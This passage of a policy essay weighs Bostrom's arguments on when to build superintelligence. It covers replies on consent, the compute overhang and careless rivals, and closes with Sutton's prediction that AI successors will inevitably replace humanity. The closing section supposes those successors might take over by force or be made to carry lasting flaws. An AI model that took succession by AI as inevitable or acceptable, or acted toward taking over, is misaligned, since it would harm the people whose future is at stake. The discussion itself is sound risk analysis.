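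Averages obscure a conflict between people's interests, though. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. A healthy 25-year-old can wait 20 years for a cure for ageing, but most 80-year-olds would die first. He argues that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should generally favour a shorter delay. Benefits to future generations would not compensate the people who died waiting, and supporters of a long pause should admit that they are asking those people to accept that loss.

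### Replies to the case for haste

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he would not endorse the paper's standard all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view. Critics there replied that people alive today also care about their children's future and want the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves out both concerns.

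In a note, Bostrom says that the risk in his condition for an immediate launch could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 96 per cent of the population so that the remaining 4 per cent could live for 1,400 years would then satisfy the condition. Almost everybody would find that monstrous, so something besides average life expectancy must matter, even to people who care only about those now alive.

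In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. Unlike a patient considering surgery, someone who lives far from any AI laboratory and has never heard of alignment cannot refuse the risk.

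A delay might also do less harm than Bostrom's figures imply, because medical research could continue without superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow AI from their treaty, and researchers could keep using existing models. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much economic growth people would lose if they could still adapt today's best models and build new tools and companies around them, but he has not seen a great analysis of this. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would change his results. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence.

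In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, though he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He assumes that safety research would progress fastest once AGI exists, because researchers could then examine the actual system and get help from it. This is a good reason to save some of the delay for that stage, but a pause is also hardest to maintain then, because someone may copy or steal the finished weights.

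### The overhang objection

Critics of a pause worry that when it ended, developers could make several years of progress almost at once, because chips and methods would have kept improving while a ban limited the size of training runs. Researchers call this stored potential an overhang. If a ban lasted ten years and chips improved at their usual 1.37-fold a year, the same money would buy about 23 times as much computation at the end. If methods also continued to improve threefold a year, the same training budget would be about 1.4 million times as effective.

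A jump would be dangerous because developers would rush through the levels of ability at which they most need to be careful, and society would have no experience with the intermediate systems. Bostrom mentions the more extreme possibility that the pause holds until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it. In the 20-year example, either outcome could push the final risk above the original 20 per cent, making the delay harmful.

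AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* replies that a jump would happen only if governments lifted the limit suddenly or developers found a way around it, and if developers could then catch up with where they would have been without it. Governments could instead raise a ceiling in stages, as Plan A would. Developers would probably not catch up completely, because they learn from each large training run how to do the next one, and the income from each generation of models pays for the next. AI Impacts also notes that policies that make computation more expensive or slow the spread of ideas do not create an overhang in the same way.

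The reply is convincing for a short pause or a well-managed one. It is weaker for a long ban that collapses in a crisis, because nobody would then be raising the limits in stages. The size of the overhang depends on what can still improve during the ban. Restricting research and chip production would keep it smaller than restricting only training runs, but enforcement would be harder and more intrusive.

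### If only the careful stop

A pause could also put the wrong people in the lead, because companies that worry about safety are more likely to join a voluntary pause than those that don't. According to Bostrom, work might also move underground or to less cooperative countries, and a ban that exempted national security would shift it to the military, where the public could see less of it.

Suppose that a careful developer would create a 20 per cent risk if it built superintelligence now, but only a 10 per cent risk if it first paused for research. A careless rival would create a 40 per cent risk, and overtakes the careful developer during the pause with probability q. The overall risk after a pause is

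0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.1 + 0.3q

This is lower than the original 20 per cent only if q is less than one third. A pause by the careful developer alone therefore makes sense while its lead is secure, but can easily backfire once it isn't. As costs fall, more rivals can overtake, so q rises for a pause of any given length.

The simplest response is for the leader to pause only while its lead lasts. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he points out that the leaders are only a few months ahead, and that it may be unclear who is leading. A longer pause would have to include the rivals. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

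Including everyone creates the opposite danger, that nobody will ever start again. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another delay, even after those who were healthy at the start have grown old. He expects competition to prevent this unless one authority controls the decision. Cheap AI lets more developers compete, which makes restraint hard to keep but also makes endless postponement less likely.

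These objections are good reasons to reject particular kinds of restraint, such as a long voluntary pause by the most careful company. But they count against the general claim that restraint is pointless because it will fail, since an overhang or a careless builder can make the outcome worse only if it matters how restraint ends.

### What inevitability leaves open about succession

Sutton predicts that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. Even if he is right, succession could happen in ten years or in a thousand. The successors might be kind or indifferent, conscious or not, and they might take over with most people's agreement or by force.

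In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a way to compare such differences. He plots how much value humanity produces at each moment and measures the value of the whole future by the area under the curve. Anyone who thinks the lives of humanity's successors would be valuable too could extend the curve to cover them. Delaying the successors by 20 years would remove a strip 20 years wide from that area. Giving them better values would raise the curve for as long as they lasted. If they lasted a billion years, making their lives 1 per cent better would be worth as much as ten million years of their existence.

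Someone who welcomes AI succession can still want to delay it if people would use the time to make better successors, and someone who dreads it can want the same delay for the sake of the humans who would live in the meantime. Neither has reason to want a delay that would leave the work to a more careless developer, because the successors' flaws might last as long as the successors themselves.
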